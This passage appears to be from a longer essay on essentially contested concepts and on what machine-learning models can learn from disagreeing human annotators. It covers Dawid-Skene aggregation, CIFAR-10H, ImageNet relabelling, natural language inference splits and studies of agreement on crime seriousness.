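Barry Clarke (1979) reports in *Eccentrically Contested Concepts* that K. I. Macdonald attributed disputes about power to people's differing values, not to the concept. If so, a developer who knew a judge's values could in principle work out that judge's verdicts, and there would be as many targets to learn as there are sets of values. Lukes (1977) objected in *A Reply to K. I. Macdonald* that Macdonald had called the claim that power is essentially contested a mistake without showing what the mistake was. But Lukes himself held that any use of "power" was tied to value assumptions, and it is hard to see what evidence could show whether those assumptions are part of the concept or separate from it.

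### What would make a dispute essential?

Clarke distinguished calling a concept contested from calling it contestable. The first claim is that people dispute the concept, which anyone can check by observing what they say. The second is that the concept itself gives rise to the disputes, and supporting it requires identifying the feature that produces them. Labels on which judges disagree can support only the first claim, which does not settle whether there is one target or several. Other theorists have preferred more modest terms, such as Michael Freeden's "effectively contestable".

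Van der Burg accepts that the two claims are different and tries to supply the missing feature. He proposes that essentially contestable concepts refer to ideals, or to things that we can fully understand only in the light of ideals. He keeps the first four of Gallie's conditions as the core, uses the fifth to separate contested concepts from merely contestable ones, and drops the exemplar and the benefits of competition. His proposal explains why people don't have endless moral arguments about what counts as a tree. But people can still dispute whether a concept refers to an ideal. Legal positivists think they can define law by describing features such as its sources, while their opponents think that a definition must mention the ideal of legality. The two camps therefore disagree about whether law is an essentially contested concept. Van der Burg's account allows several defensible conceptions,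 but someone must first decide whether the word refers to an ideal, which can't be determined from the labels.

John Gray worried that the thesis undermines itself. If every use of "justice" is open to equally good objections, nobody has a reason to prefer their own, and people who understood this would stop arguing. But essentially contested concepts are supposed to be ones that people defend with respectable arguments. Karklina, in *Why human dignity is not an essentially contested concept*, quotes Gray's verdict that the strong form of the thesis leads to a "probably self-defeating" nihilism, and Clarke's that it brings in radical relativism. On that reading, there is no target to learn, because any answer would be as good as any other.

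A concept can be essentially contested and still have some uses that are better justified than others, even if no method would bring everyone to agree. Van der Burg gives the example of two attorneys in a court case, who may each sincerely believe that their own interpretation is the better one. Pennanen also thinks that critics cannot plausibly accuse Gallie of radical relativism, since Gallie allowed that some changes of side are more reasonable than others.

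Karklina turns the objection into a dilemma. Either the rival conceptions share a core that everyone accepts, in which case the concept is not essentially contested, or they share nothing, in which case any conception counts. This seems too quick, because people can share a core and still dispute the rest indefinitely. Rawls's concept of justice, for example, rules out paying Ben by the colour of his eyes but doesn't settle whether he should get $300 or $400.

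Christine Swanton raised a different difficulty in 1985. Even if people will never stop disputing a concept, and its complexity explains why, one conception could still be the best. An endless dispute shows only that the best conception, if there is one, doesn't win everybody over, perhaps because some people are stubborn or have something to lose. Gallie had said that no general principle could decide which use was best, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could prove a conception to be the best, but it does not follow that there is no best conception. Swanton's objection leaves open that there is one best conception for a machine to learn, but the machine could not identify it from the judges' labels alone.

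The exemplar was also criticized. According to Pennanen, Ernest Gellner suspected Gallie of hiding a perfect, uncontested version of each concept in "some Platonic heaven", where it would end all discussion if anyone could reach it. For many words, no exemplar comes to mind. Jeremy Waldron looked at "the rule of law", which both sides invoked in the fight over Florida's votes in the 2000 presidential election. He suggested that its users share the problem of how to make the law rule rather than the people who hold office, and that each conception is a proposed solution. This gives several targets with a common test, which is how well each proposal restrains officials, although people will also dispute what counts as restraint.

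Human dignity partly fits Waldron's pattern. The states that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 could agree on the phrase because nobody defined it, and Karklina regards this vagueness as a virtue. Since then, she notes, courts in many countries have come to treat dignity as including at least three things: the intrinsic worth of every human being, a ban on treatment that disregards this worth, and limits on what a state may do to an individual. She finds it less clear that dignity meets Gallie's exemplar condition, but she rejects his label mainly because the courts already agree to some degree. She wants lawyers to look for the common meaning rather than excuse themselves from the task. Her position implies that dignity is one concept whose meaning is still being worked out.

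### Disagreeing with different criteria

The remaining problem is how Ana's and Ben's judges can disagree if they use different criteria. Brun acknowledges in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts* that this is a challenge, because people who dispute such concepts are especially prone to talking past each other.

Simon Evnine's answer relies on the history of the word. Many philosophers of language hold that what a word refers to need not depend on what its speakers believe. People who thought water was an element were talking about the same liquid as people who think it is a compound, because both used the word for the stuff in rivers and lakes. Similarly, believers with incompatible criteria for a Christian life can refer to one tradition, since their uses descend from the same exemplar. Pennanen reports that Evnine therefore sees these disputes as fights over who owns a tradition, not strictly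 over a concept. Evnine calls the potential for such fights "endemic" to human traditions and thinks it highly likely that groups will come to weigh the parts of an exemplar differently, but he does not call this essential. On this account, a machine would have to learn about one tradition and several claims to be its rightful continuation. The account helps little with social justice unless someone can find the tradition that both uses continue.

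David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people can disagree even if they do not share a meaning or reference for the disputed word. In a 2013 paper they discuss an argument over whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete. Two people might know everything about the horse but mean different things by "athlete", so that each says something true. They could still disagree about how to use the word, which matters because we honour athletes. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers may be arguing about the word without saying so or realising it.

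If the workshop's judges are negotiating in this way, the label "unjust" is partly a vote on what the word should cover. Their labels describe cases using two different meanings of "unjust", and they also express a view about which meaning we should adopt. That second question may have a best answer even though neither judge has misdescribed anything. By counting the votes, a developer learns what most judges wanted the word to cover, but not whether they had good reasons.

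Pekka Väyrynen doubts Waldron's suggestion that contestability may be part of a word's meaning. Waldron wrote that the word "freedom" is "a verbal arena" for our disagreements about human agency, and that a speaker who doesn't realize this has not understood how people use it. If Waldron is right, a competent machine would have to learn both a verdict and the fact that it is disputed. In Väyrynen's favor, ordinary words also combine several features that people weigh differently. A doctor and an athlete may disagree about whether a thin marathon runner with bad knees is healthy, but nobody concludes that "healthy" has a special kind of meaning. They may understand the word alike and differ about how much knees matter. If the workshop judges are like this, they share one question about justice, and moral argument rather than the study of language has to settle whether it has one answer.

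Pennanen ends up close to Väyrynen on this point. He looks for the structure that makes a concept essentially contested, but gives up the idea that there is one. He concludes that contestability lies in a particular way of using concepts, where people try to persuade others on matters that call for a decision and allow reasonable disagreement. He also rejects the requirement of an exemplar, because people form and revise their concepts in the present and do not have to model them on the past.

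This means a concept can be more or less contestable depending on the occasion. Ana and Ben's partnership agreement might define a fair share as whatever each has produced, and their accountant or a machine could then apply "fair" all year without controversy. When Ben asks to reconsider the agreement because he can't pay his rent, he is using "fair" to persuade Ana, and last year's ledger no longer settles what the word should mean. So on Pennanen's account the number of targets depends on what people are using the word to do, and the accountant and Ben may be answering different questions even when they give the same label.

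## Photographs, diagnoses and sentence pairs: disagreement about facts and meanings

Ana's and Ben's judges disagree about justice, but people also disagree about whether the animal in a blurry photograph is a deer. Judges who sort photographs, assess patients or compare sentences usually have no cause to defend, yet they still disagree. Their disagreement gives a baseline for the moral cases. If people disagree about what is "unfair" no more often than about which animals are deer, and for the same reasons, their disagreement is weak evidence that fairness is a contested concept.

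### Anaesthetists without an answer key

The best-known method for handling such splits comes from medicine. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the correct grades.

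Their model assumes that every patient has one true grade that nobody sees, and that every doctor has an error table. The table has a row for each true grade and a column for each grade the doctor might write. One row might show that when the true grade is 2, the doctor writes 2 in 80 percent of cases and 1 in the other 20 percent. Because the table records the direction of a doctor's errors, the model can correct for one who habitually rates patients as healthier than they are.

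If the tables are known, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possible true label, in a form that Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) set out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*:

Pr(true label is *k*, given the verdicts) ∝ π<sub>k</sub> × θ<sub>1</sub> × θ<sub>2</sub> × … × θ<sub>J</sub>

Here π<sub>k</sub> is the share of all items whose true label is *k*, and θ<sub>j</sub> is the probability, read from judge *j*'s table, that the judge would give their actual verdict if the truth were *k*. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question. The first, who is right 90 percent of the time, says yes. The other two, who are each right 60 percent of the time, say no. Before anyone votes, yes and no are equally likely.

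| If the truth is | Starting share | First judge says yes | Second says no | Third says no | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.072 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.018 |

The probability of yes is 0.072/(0.072 + 0.018), or 0.8. A majority vote would have given the answer no. Six of the weaker judges would all have to say no to outweigh the first judge.

Nobody knows the judges' accuracies in advance, so the method estimates the accuracies and the true labels in turn. It starts from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority verdicts, and fills in each judge's table by comparing the judge's verdicts with the guess. It then uses the tables to recompute the labels, as above, and uses the new labels to update the tables. In the example, the item now counts as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no, so the second and third judges' tables each record 0.8 of an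 error. The method repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene called this "a slow but sure way" to reach the estimates that make the observed verdicts most probable.

The verdicts alone, however, cannot establish which answers are right. If every hidden yes became a no and every hidden no a yes, and the rows of every judge's table were swapped to match, the observed verdicts would be exactly as probable as before. The method chooses between these two versions by assuming that judges are mostly right. The software of Pullin and colleagues makes this assumption explicit. By default, it behaves as if each judge had already given about eight verdicts per true label and got 60 percent of them right.

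That assumption is sensible for anaesthetists, but on a contested concept it leads the method to treat a dissenting group's view as error. Suppose ten judges assess 100 rent increases. All ten call 30 of them unfair and another 30 fair. On the remaining 40, seven judges say "unfair" because they think a long tenancy earns protection, while three say "fair" because they think the market settles the matter. The majority verdicts make 70 increases unfair. By that standard, the seven make no errors, and the three miss 40 of the 70, or 57 percent. When the method recomputes the labels with these error rates, the seven outweigh the three even more heavily than before, so the labels stay the same and the process stops.

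If the developer had hired seven judges who trust the market and three who don't, the judges who believe in protection would have had the bad tables. The method accurately describes the three judges as applying "unfair" to fewer things than their colleagues, as people with a higher threshold would. The mistake is to call that an error rate. Pullin and colleagues allow for this problem when they write that the aim is to find the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

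Later work relaxed the assumption of a single answer. Xu and Jurgens describe NUTMEG, a method that Ivey and colleagues published in 2025. It estimates the judges' competence and a separate answer for each demographic group. The method could separate two parties if they coincided with two of these groups. If the three market believers had the same ages and backgrounds as the seven, it would probably lose their view again.

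### Deer, horses and 51 pairs of eyes

A photograph of a truck shows a truck whatever anybody calls it, and people rarely mislabel sharp photographs. To get a useful amount of disagreement, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, used pictures only 32 pixels wide and 32 high. These were the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as cat, deer, ship and truck. The researchers recruited 2,571 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each person sorted 200 photographs. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials to check attention, and the researchers dropped 14 people who got too many of these wrong. The remaining 511,400 labels, about 51 per photograph, make up the CIFAR-10H dataset.

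*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that the judges were unanimous on only 35.7 percent of the photographs. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports unanimity on more than 80 percent, probably because it first reduces the ten categories to a yes-or-no question such as "cat or not", and judges almost never label a truck as a cat.

Even the lower figure is less dramatic than it looks, because occasional stray answers are enough to make unanimity among 51 people uncommon. If every judge strayed from the common answer on a random 2 percent of photographs, all 51 would agree on only 35.7 percent of them (0.98<sup>51</sup>). Three such judges would be unanimous on 94 percent of the photographs, and 100 judges on 13 percent. *CROWDLAB* (2022), which proposes another way to merge judges' labels, treats agreement on the full collection as unrealistically high for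 testing such methods, and builds a harder test by starting from the 25 least accurate judges.

When judges disagreed, they usually confused similar things, such as deer with horses or cats with dogs. Eight models tested on the same photographs were unanimous on 83.5 percent of them, and *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* interprets the gap between this rate and the human one as a sign that the models' unanimity hides human disagreement. Part of the gap comes from having only eight models, since eight people who each strayed from the majority 2 percent of the time would be unanimous on 85 percent of the photographs. But a model that has learned only the top answer has also had no reason to learn which animals people confuse.

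Peterson and colleagues tested whether that knowledge is useful. They trained eight neural network designs on the share of judges who chose each category for a photograph and, for comparison, on the single standard label. Training on the shares raised average accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 83.5 to 84.5 percent. On pictures of related but unfamiliar things, such as an ibex for the deer category, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent. The networks trained on shares were also much less confident when they were wrong.

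A VGG model trained on single labels had a loss of 0.54 against the judges' shares on new photographs. Training on the average shares for each photograph's category lowered the loss to 0.42, and training on each photograph's own shares lowered it to 0.34. The judges' disagreement over a particular picture of a deer therefore carried information that the average for all deer pictures did not.

Each photograph still has one correct answer, even when 20 percent of the judges call the animal a horse. Accuracy is measured against that answer, and training on the distribution of judgments helped the networks find it by teaching them which things look alike. Training on the 70 percent and 30 percent of the rent case does the same thing if the target is the majority verdict, because the 30 percent then serves to help the model learn that verdict. If the target is what this public thinks, the 30 percent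 is part of the answer.

### A thousand kinds of object

Disagreement returns in a different form when pictures are sharper and there are more categories. ImageNet, the dataset researchers have used most to compare image models, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its makers searched the web for each class and asked people whether the object was in the picture. A photograph of a desk with a computer, a keyboard and a mouse therefore got whichever label the makers had searched for.

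Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet photographs used to test models. They had several models propose labels and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. Five people then examined each of the remaining 24,889 photographs. They answered yes or no to a proposed label only if they were 95 percent sure, and "maybe" otherwise. The researchers merged the answers with Dawid and Skene's method. For animals, they also counted the original label as a sixth judge's answer, because ImageNet's makers had drawn on expert websites. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The researchers set aside the other 3,163, which had no label.

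Here the 1979 method could be checked against the labels that five computer vision experts had given to 256 of the photographs. It matched the experts better than a simple majority vote did. The majority vote found only 71.8 percent of the labels that most of the experts gave.

The relabelling also showed that some models had learned patterns in the original labelling process, including which of several correct answers it tended to record. A photograph in the class "desktop computer", for example, usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and any of those labels would be true. A model that picked one of the true labels at random would match the original ImageNet label about 30 percent of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71.1 percent of the time. Learning these patterns had raised their test scores. Nothing in the method prevents the same thing from happening with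 labels for harm or fairness, where it would be much harder to notice.

Six years later, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the same 50,000 photographs from scratch for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They trained seven people in-house and gave them suggestions from models. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, 33.3 percent of the photographs deserved several labels, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Some errors were factual. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, a species from the other side of the Atlantic. The two look almost identical to a non-expert, and the researchers confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

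Biologists could not settle other questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face. The team had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but each batch of pictures raised new questions of this sort, and it had to decide the answers itself. Toy guns are now labelled as guns with an extra tag for imitations, and reflections get their own tag. The team first told the judges to label every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each person chose to look, so it switched to objects that stand out at first sight. Earlier relabelling projects had found several valid labels on 11.0 to 21.6 percent of the photographs, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their own higher figure to having begun with the exhaustive rule. The measured share of photographs that show more than one thing therefore depends partly on the instructions.

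Correcting the labels also raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5 to 77.6 percent on the same photographs. EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, gained only 0.05 points. This fits the earlier suspicion that models trained on ImageNet had learned patterns peculiar to the old labels as well as how to recognize the objects.

### Is it raining?

In natural language inference, judges read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the first is "A boy is holding an open umbrella" and the second is "It is raining." Some people answer that it follows, because umbrellas are for rain. Others answer "neither", because it might be sunny or he might be in a shop. Both groups know the same facts about umbrellas and have no values at stake, but they differ over how likely something must be before it "follows".

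For years the standard collections had around five labels per pair and kept the majority verdict. Five labels are too few to show whether a split is an accident. If 90 percent of people would say "follows" and the rest would answer differently by mistake, five judges will split three to two for "follows" about 7 percent of the time. If 60 percent would say "follows" and 40 percent really disagree, that split will occur about 35 percent of the time, so a developer who sees it can't be sure which kind of pair it is. In the second case, most of the five judges will also give the minority's answer 32 percent of the time, and that answer will be recorded as the majority verdict. With 100 judges the two cases are easy to tell apart, because the first will produce around 10 dissenters and practically never 40.

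Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran this kind of test in 2019, asking about 50 people to rate each sentence pair. On many pairs, the splits persisted as more ratings came in and when the researchers changed how much surrounding text the judges saw. Plank gives their estimate as plausible variation in at least 20 percent of the data. If people had split because the sentences left out some fact, more context should have brought them together. The added context may not have contained the missing fact, but the disagreement that remained when the context changed suggests that some people were applying different standards for "follows".

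In 2020, Nie and colleagues released ChaosNLI, for which they collected 100 labels on each of 4,645 items from existing datasets. Models of the time were nearly perfect on the items where people agreed and little better than guessing on those where people were divided. The scoring partly explains this gap. When an item splits 55 to 45, the recorded answer would often change with a new set of judges, so no model can reliably predict it.

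Researchers then studied the reasons for the splits. The 500 pairs on which Weber-Genzel and colleagues had judges review their own labels came from this collection. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) studied the question in political tweets in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part. One tweet says that someone who mandated a useless vaccine should go to jail, with the unstated premise that mandating it was wrong. At least three judges read each of 1,482 tweets about Covid or immigration and decided whether it contained an enthymeme. Although their guidelines tied every unstated part to a recognized pattern of argument, the judges reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.516.

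Pastor and Oostdijk trace this disagreement to two sources. Judges apply the guidelines inconsistently because the task is complicated, and they interpret a writer's meaning differently, which no guideline will prevent. In preliminary experiments, models trained on labels that kept the judges' disagreement did better than models trained on majority labels, with the largest gains on the tweets judges disagreed on most. So models can still learn from disputed meanings, at least if people disagree about them in regular ways.

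### Judges who contradict themselves

A judge might disagree with other judges only because they are unsure of their own answer. Abercrombie and colleagues found that individual judges answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time.

Suppose a judge has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but departs from it at random with probability *p*. The judge will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), since one answer must be a departure and the other not. To match that 25 percent figure, *p* must be about 15 percent. By the same formula, two judges who share a settled view and depart from it equally often will also disagree with each other on 25 percent of items. A developer who sees a quarter of items in dispute could therefore be looking at judges who have the same views.

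The calculation assumes that departures are independent and that a judge is equally inconsistent on every item, neither of which is quite true. People probably waver most on borderline items, and a judge who remembers the first answer will look more consistent than they are. Still, if each judge labels an item only once, nobody can tell whether the judges hold stable views or would answer differently if asked again. Finding out requires asking some judges the same question twice. The first anaesthetist's three rounds of grading were a very early attempt to collect that information.

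### What talking settles

If judges disagree because someone made a mistake or misread something, discussion should resolve it. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) had groups of online workers discuss the items they disagreed on, using one fairly objective task and one subjective one. Whether a group reached agreement depended on how divided it was at the start, why it was divided, and how much and how well its members talked. Discussion also made answers more accurate, though accuracy can be measured only where there is an accepted answer.

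Volkov and colleagues more recently observed the same process with a model taking part. They looked at difficult photographs on which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, disagreed with the trained judges. In about half the cases, the judges either admitted they had been wrong or added the model's answer to their own. In the other half they kept their answers, and were right to. The judges were careful and had good tools, but it took an outside challenge to find their remaining mistakes.

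However, people who reach agreement by talking have not always discovered a fact. They did with the snake, which was a sidewinder before anyone looked it up. With the toy gun, the team chose a rule, and it could have chosen the opposite one without misdescribing any picture. A group that agrees about the umbrella may have discovered a fact, chosen a rule, or simply deferred to whoever argued longest. This matters for contested concepts because Gallie thought that a perfectly good argument over one could still convert only some of the listeners. If ten judges agree after discussion that the rent was unfair, their agreement doesn't show that the other view was a mistake.

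The toy gun also shows why some disputes about meaning end so easily. The tag lets people call it both a gun and a toy, so nobody has to give up their description. Tags would not help Ana and Ben, because they still have to divide the money.

### Against moral labels

The figures mostly cannot be used to rank photographs, sentences and moral verdicts by how much people agree about them.

| What judges decided | Judges per item | Reported agreement |
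|---|---|---|
| Which of ten things a tiny photograph shows | About 51 | Unanimous on 35.7% of photographs |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (Weber-Genzel and colleagues) | 4 | Alpha 0.35, or 0.50 after judges reviewed their labels |
| Whether a political tweet has an unstated part (Pastor and Oostdijk) | 3 to 5 | Alpha 0.516 |
| Whether a post is hateful, by the judge's own lights (Röttger and colleagues) | 20 | Two judges agree on 73.9% of posts |
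| Whether a post is hateful, by detailed guidelines (Röttger and colleagues) | 20 | Two judges agree on 93.7% of posts |

The 35.7 percent figure measures unanimity among 51 judges and the 73.9 percent figure measures agreement between two, so comparing them doesn't show that people find deer harder to recognize than hatred. An even 2 percent rate of straying would produce the first figure, yet two judges would still agree on about 96 percent of photographs. The two studies that report alpha are closer to comparable, and the task without political content has the lower score. Its sentence pairs came from a collection full of known disagreements, so they are weak evidence about sentences in general, but they do show that an alpha around 0.5 can occur without moral or political language.

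Only the last two rows use the same posts and the same measure. Together with the calculation about self-contradiction, they allow a rough test of whether carelessness explains the disagreement. Two judges using detailed guidelines disagreed on 6.3 percent of posts, which would happen if each judge slipped at random on about 3 percent of them. So people seldom slip when they read these posts with a rule in front of them. Two judges using their own standards disagreed on 26.1 percent, about four times as often, and careless clicking is unlikely to account for the difference.

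The totals can't distinguish between the two remaining possibilities. The 20 judges may each have a steady view of what is hateful and differ from one another, or they may share much the same view and apply it inconsistently. If they share a view, a rate of self-contradiction like the one Abercrombie and colleagues found would produce nearly all of the 26.1 percent, but their figure comes from other tasks. Settling the question would require showing the same judges the same posts again some weeks later. If the judges have steady but different views, a model could learn 20 patterns of verdicts and be right or wrong about each. If they apply a shared view inconsistently, there would be one noisy pattern to learn. Gallie's remark that a person's use of a contested word today is no sure guide to their next use would then be true of hatefulness simply because people are not very consistent.

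## Crimes and everyday wrongs: agreement at the centre, dispute at the edge

People who argue over whether a post is hateful or a rent is unfair can usually name some examples they agree on. A *paradigm case* is an item on which nearly all competent judges give the same verdict. Stabbing a stranger for his wallet is a paradigm case of wrongdoing. The *contested periphery* is the set of items on which competent judges persistently disagree. If moral words have paradigm cases, and disagreement grows as items become less like them, a machine can learn from the agreed verdicts and may be able to generalise to less similar items. Gallie accepted that some moral appraisals win universal assent, but he thought we can learn little about the rest from them.

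### Twenty-four crimes in order

Legal scholars have often doubted that ordinary people agree on what punishment crimes deserve. In 1992 David Dolinko challenged readers to rank a list that included insider trading, attempted burglary, cocaine possession and a racist cross-burning. Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, argued that such doubts are mistaken about the core of criminal law, which they took to be physical aggression, taking things without consent and deception in transactions.

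In their main study, people ranked 24 cards, each briefly describing something a person did, by how much punishment was deserved. According to Robinson's *Criminal Law's Core Principles*, the cards covered theft, fraud, assault, robbery, kidnapping, rape, several kinds of killing, and torture. Some added self-defence, provocation, duress, a mistake or mental illness. Across all pairs of cards, people agreed on 96 percent of judgments about which deserved more punishment.

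Robinson and Kurzban also reported Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. If *m* judges each rank *n* items, then

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

Each item's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If three judges all rank a shortchanged customer, a robbery and a murder in that order, from least to most serious, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, *S* is 18 and *W* is 1. If one of them ranks the robbery as less serious than the shortchanging, the totals are 4, 5 and 9, *S* is 14 and *W* is 0.78.

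For the 24 cards, *W* was 0.95. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) compares this with other tasks. People judging brightness in an experiment also reached 0.95. *W* was 0.52 for readers of travel magazines ranking eight destinations, and 0.095 for economists ranking the top 20 journals in their field.

These comparisons slightly favour the crimes, because the cards ran from petty dishonesty to murder and torture, while the 20 journals were all leading ones. *W* depends on how different the items are, much as kappa depends on the mix of yeses and noes, and it would probably fall if people had to rank 24 burglaries. Agreement on 96 percent of pairs also allows many disagreements about neighbouring cards. With 24 cards there are 276 pairs. Someone who swapped the first card in the shared order with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on,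 would still agree with that order on 264 pairs, which is 96 percent.

The sample was also fairly uniform, since 94 percent had at least a four-year degree and 91 percent were white. An online repeat also found very high agreement. Robinson also cites a much broader survey by Graeme Newman, published in 1976, in which 2,360 people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated serious offences on a 12-point scale. Newman found general agreement across the countries on how the offences ranked.

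Jones and colleagues argue that each society must first choose its heaviest punishment, which might be death or fifteen years in prison. It then needs only the ranking to place the other offenders below the worst one. Two people who rank every crime alike can therefore still give different sentences if they start from different maximums.

People can also disagree about where crime begins. One card described someone who took food away from an all-you-can-eat buffet, against the buffet's rules. A later article, *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* (Robinson, Jones and Kurzban, 2010), reports near consensus on where this case ranked but disagreement over whether it deserved criminal punishment at all. The buffet would be a paradigm case for a developer who asked judges "Is this worse than shortchanging a customer?" and a contested one for a developer who asked "Is this a crime?", even though the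 judges' opinions about it would be the same.

### Twelve crimes that divided people

Robinson and Kurzban chose a second set of cases to provoke disagreement. Orin Kerr, a law professor who reviewed the work for Jotwell in 2010, describes 12 scenarios on publicly debated subjects, including drunk driving, drugs, late-term abortion and prostitution. People disagreed about which were more serious and about how they compared with traditional crimes. Marijuana use deserved no punishment according to 21.9 percent, and 23.4 percent said the same of prostitution and 42.2 percent of bestiality, although all three scenarios described crimes under the law at the time.

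Robinson and colleagues describe the results of the two studies as a continuum, with near unanimity in a small core and increasing disagreement towards the periphery. A machine learning values from disagreeing judges would need this pattern. But the researchers picked both sets of cases, so the studies cannot show what share of real moral questions falls near the centre.

Robinson says that the kinds of offence on the 24 cards represent 94.9 percent of the offences committed in the United States, but this figure does not measure the share of offences on which people agree. It comes from a government report on criminal victimization, which draws on a survey of victims. People who smoke marijuana or pay for sex do not usually report themselves as victims, so the total leaves out many of the offences on which the second study found disagreement. The figure also counts offences by kind, and people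 can dispute a particular theft even when it belongs to one of the agreed kinds.

### Who counts as a murderer?

In *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2010) objected that people disagree deeply about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. Their opening example was a man who could steal a bus ticket from a wealthy passenger to reach his best friend's wedding. Americans tended to think about the passenger's property, and Indians about what the man owed his friend.

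In a rejoinder later that year, *A Core of Agreement*, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman objected that the method used to write the 24 cards deliberately left out the features of each offence that people dispute. Americans may agree that murder is worse than theft, but they disagree over whether it is murder when a battered woman kills her husband in his sleep, or when a man kills an attacker he could easily have fled. They also disagree over whether squatters can acquire property rights and whether friends may share digital copies of songs. So the ranking cannot predict which real acts a given person will see as wrong, and Braman and colleagues concluded that it has no bearing on how anyone should reform the law.

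People who agree about murder may still disagree about the facts of a case, and their values may be part of the reason. Braman and colleagues cite the psychologist Mark Alicke, whose research suggests that people adjust their perceptions of intention, causation and harm to fit their norms. People who disapprove of a driver, for example, may think he caused an accident that others put down to bad luck. If Alicke is right, judges who agree that causing harm is wrong will still disagree systematically about who caused it. A developer who asked only factual questions, as Balagopalan and colleagues did for their clothing and pet codes, could not be sure that the judges' values had not affected the answers.

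### A core that agreement defines

Robinson and colleagues replied that their critics had misread them. They were disputing the claim that people agree about no individual cases. They had never claimed that people agree about every theft or killing, and their second study documented disagreement about sexual offences. They define the core as whatever draws high agreement across demographic groups, so research must establish what it contains. One of their cards described a thief taking a clock radio from a car. They say agreement would have been lower if he had taken the ashes of the owner's father, because people value ashes differently. To represent fraud, they chose a clerk who shortchanges a customer, because nearly everyone expects correct change.

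They also thought the bus ticket example confused two questions. Everyone in it, including the man at the bus station, presumably thinks stealing is wrong. The disagreement is over whether reaching the wedding justifies the theft, and people who value weddings differently will disagree about that.

The existence of an agreed core is not trivial, even though people agree about it by definition. The way Robinson and Kurzban constructed the cards is not trivial either. They began with general principles that they expected nearly everyone to accept: injuring a person is worse than damaging property, a serious injury is worse than a slight one, and harming someone on purpose is worse than doing so recklessly, which is worse than doing so negligently. They then wrote cases that involved only those principles and correctly predicted that people would agree about them too. A machine would have to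 do something similar to learn from agreed cases and extend its learning to new ones.

Robinson and colleagues challenged their critics to produce the same high agreement on the cases that had divided people. They added that once a disputed fact has destroyed agreement, no further facts will restore it, which seems too strong. If the thief who took the ashes also beat the owner unconscious, nearly everyone would rank the incident above the theft of a clock radio, whatever they thought about ashes. Robinson and colleagues allow for this elsewhere in the article, where they say that people will agree if the competing interests are far enough apart. Braman and colleagues did not take up the challenge, which they thought irrelevant to their point about how people classify real acts.

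The critics are right that the ranking doesn't settle the case of the sleeping husband, but it may still help. People on both sides accept that killing needs a justification and that a threat to one's life can be one, and they look for evidence of that threat. A machine that had learned this much could identify the relevant facts, but not whether a threat that might return in the morning was enough to justify the killing.

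The two sides also disagreed about whether the core could change. Robinson and colleagues think that views shared by people of every income, religion and politics must be hard to shift. Their example is the widespread intuition that murder deserves more punishment than attempted murder, even if the victim survived only because he bent down to tie his shoe. Law professors regularly argue that luck should make no difference, but they persuade only a minority of their students. If the intuition is that hard to change, a model trained on it should remain accurate for a long time. But agreement today is rather indirect evidence that a view will last, since a whole society can change its mind.

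### Rules for a five-year-old

Everyday wrongs are less dramatic than crimes and far more numerous. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, collected 104,000 short descriptions of real situations, mostly from advice columns, confessions and an online forum for people who wonder whether they behaved badly. Paid workers wrote between one and five *rules of thumb* for each situation, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The researchers asked them for the kind of basic rule that an adult would explain to a five-year-old. The workers wrote 292,000 rules in total, then labelled them for features such as legality and cultural pressure.

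For two of the labels, workers estimated on a scale from 0 to 4 how many people probably agreed with each rule, and how many probably agreed with the judgment of the action it described. Each answer is one judge's estimate of what other people think, which is different from the label distribution. Someone with like-minded friends might expect everyone to agree with a rule that half the country rejects.

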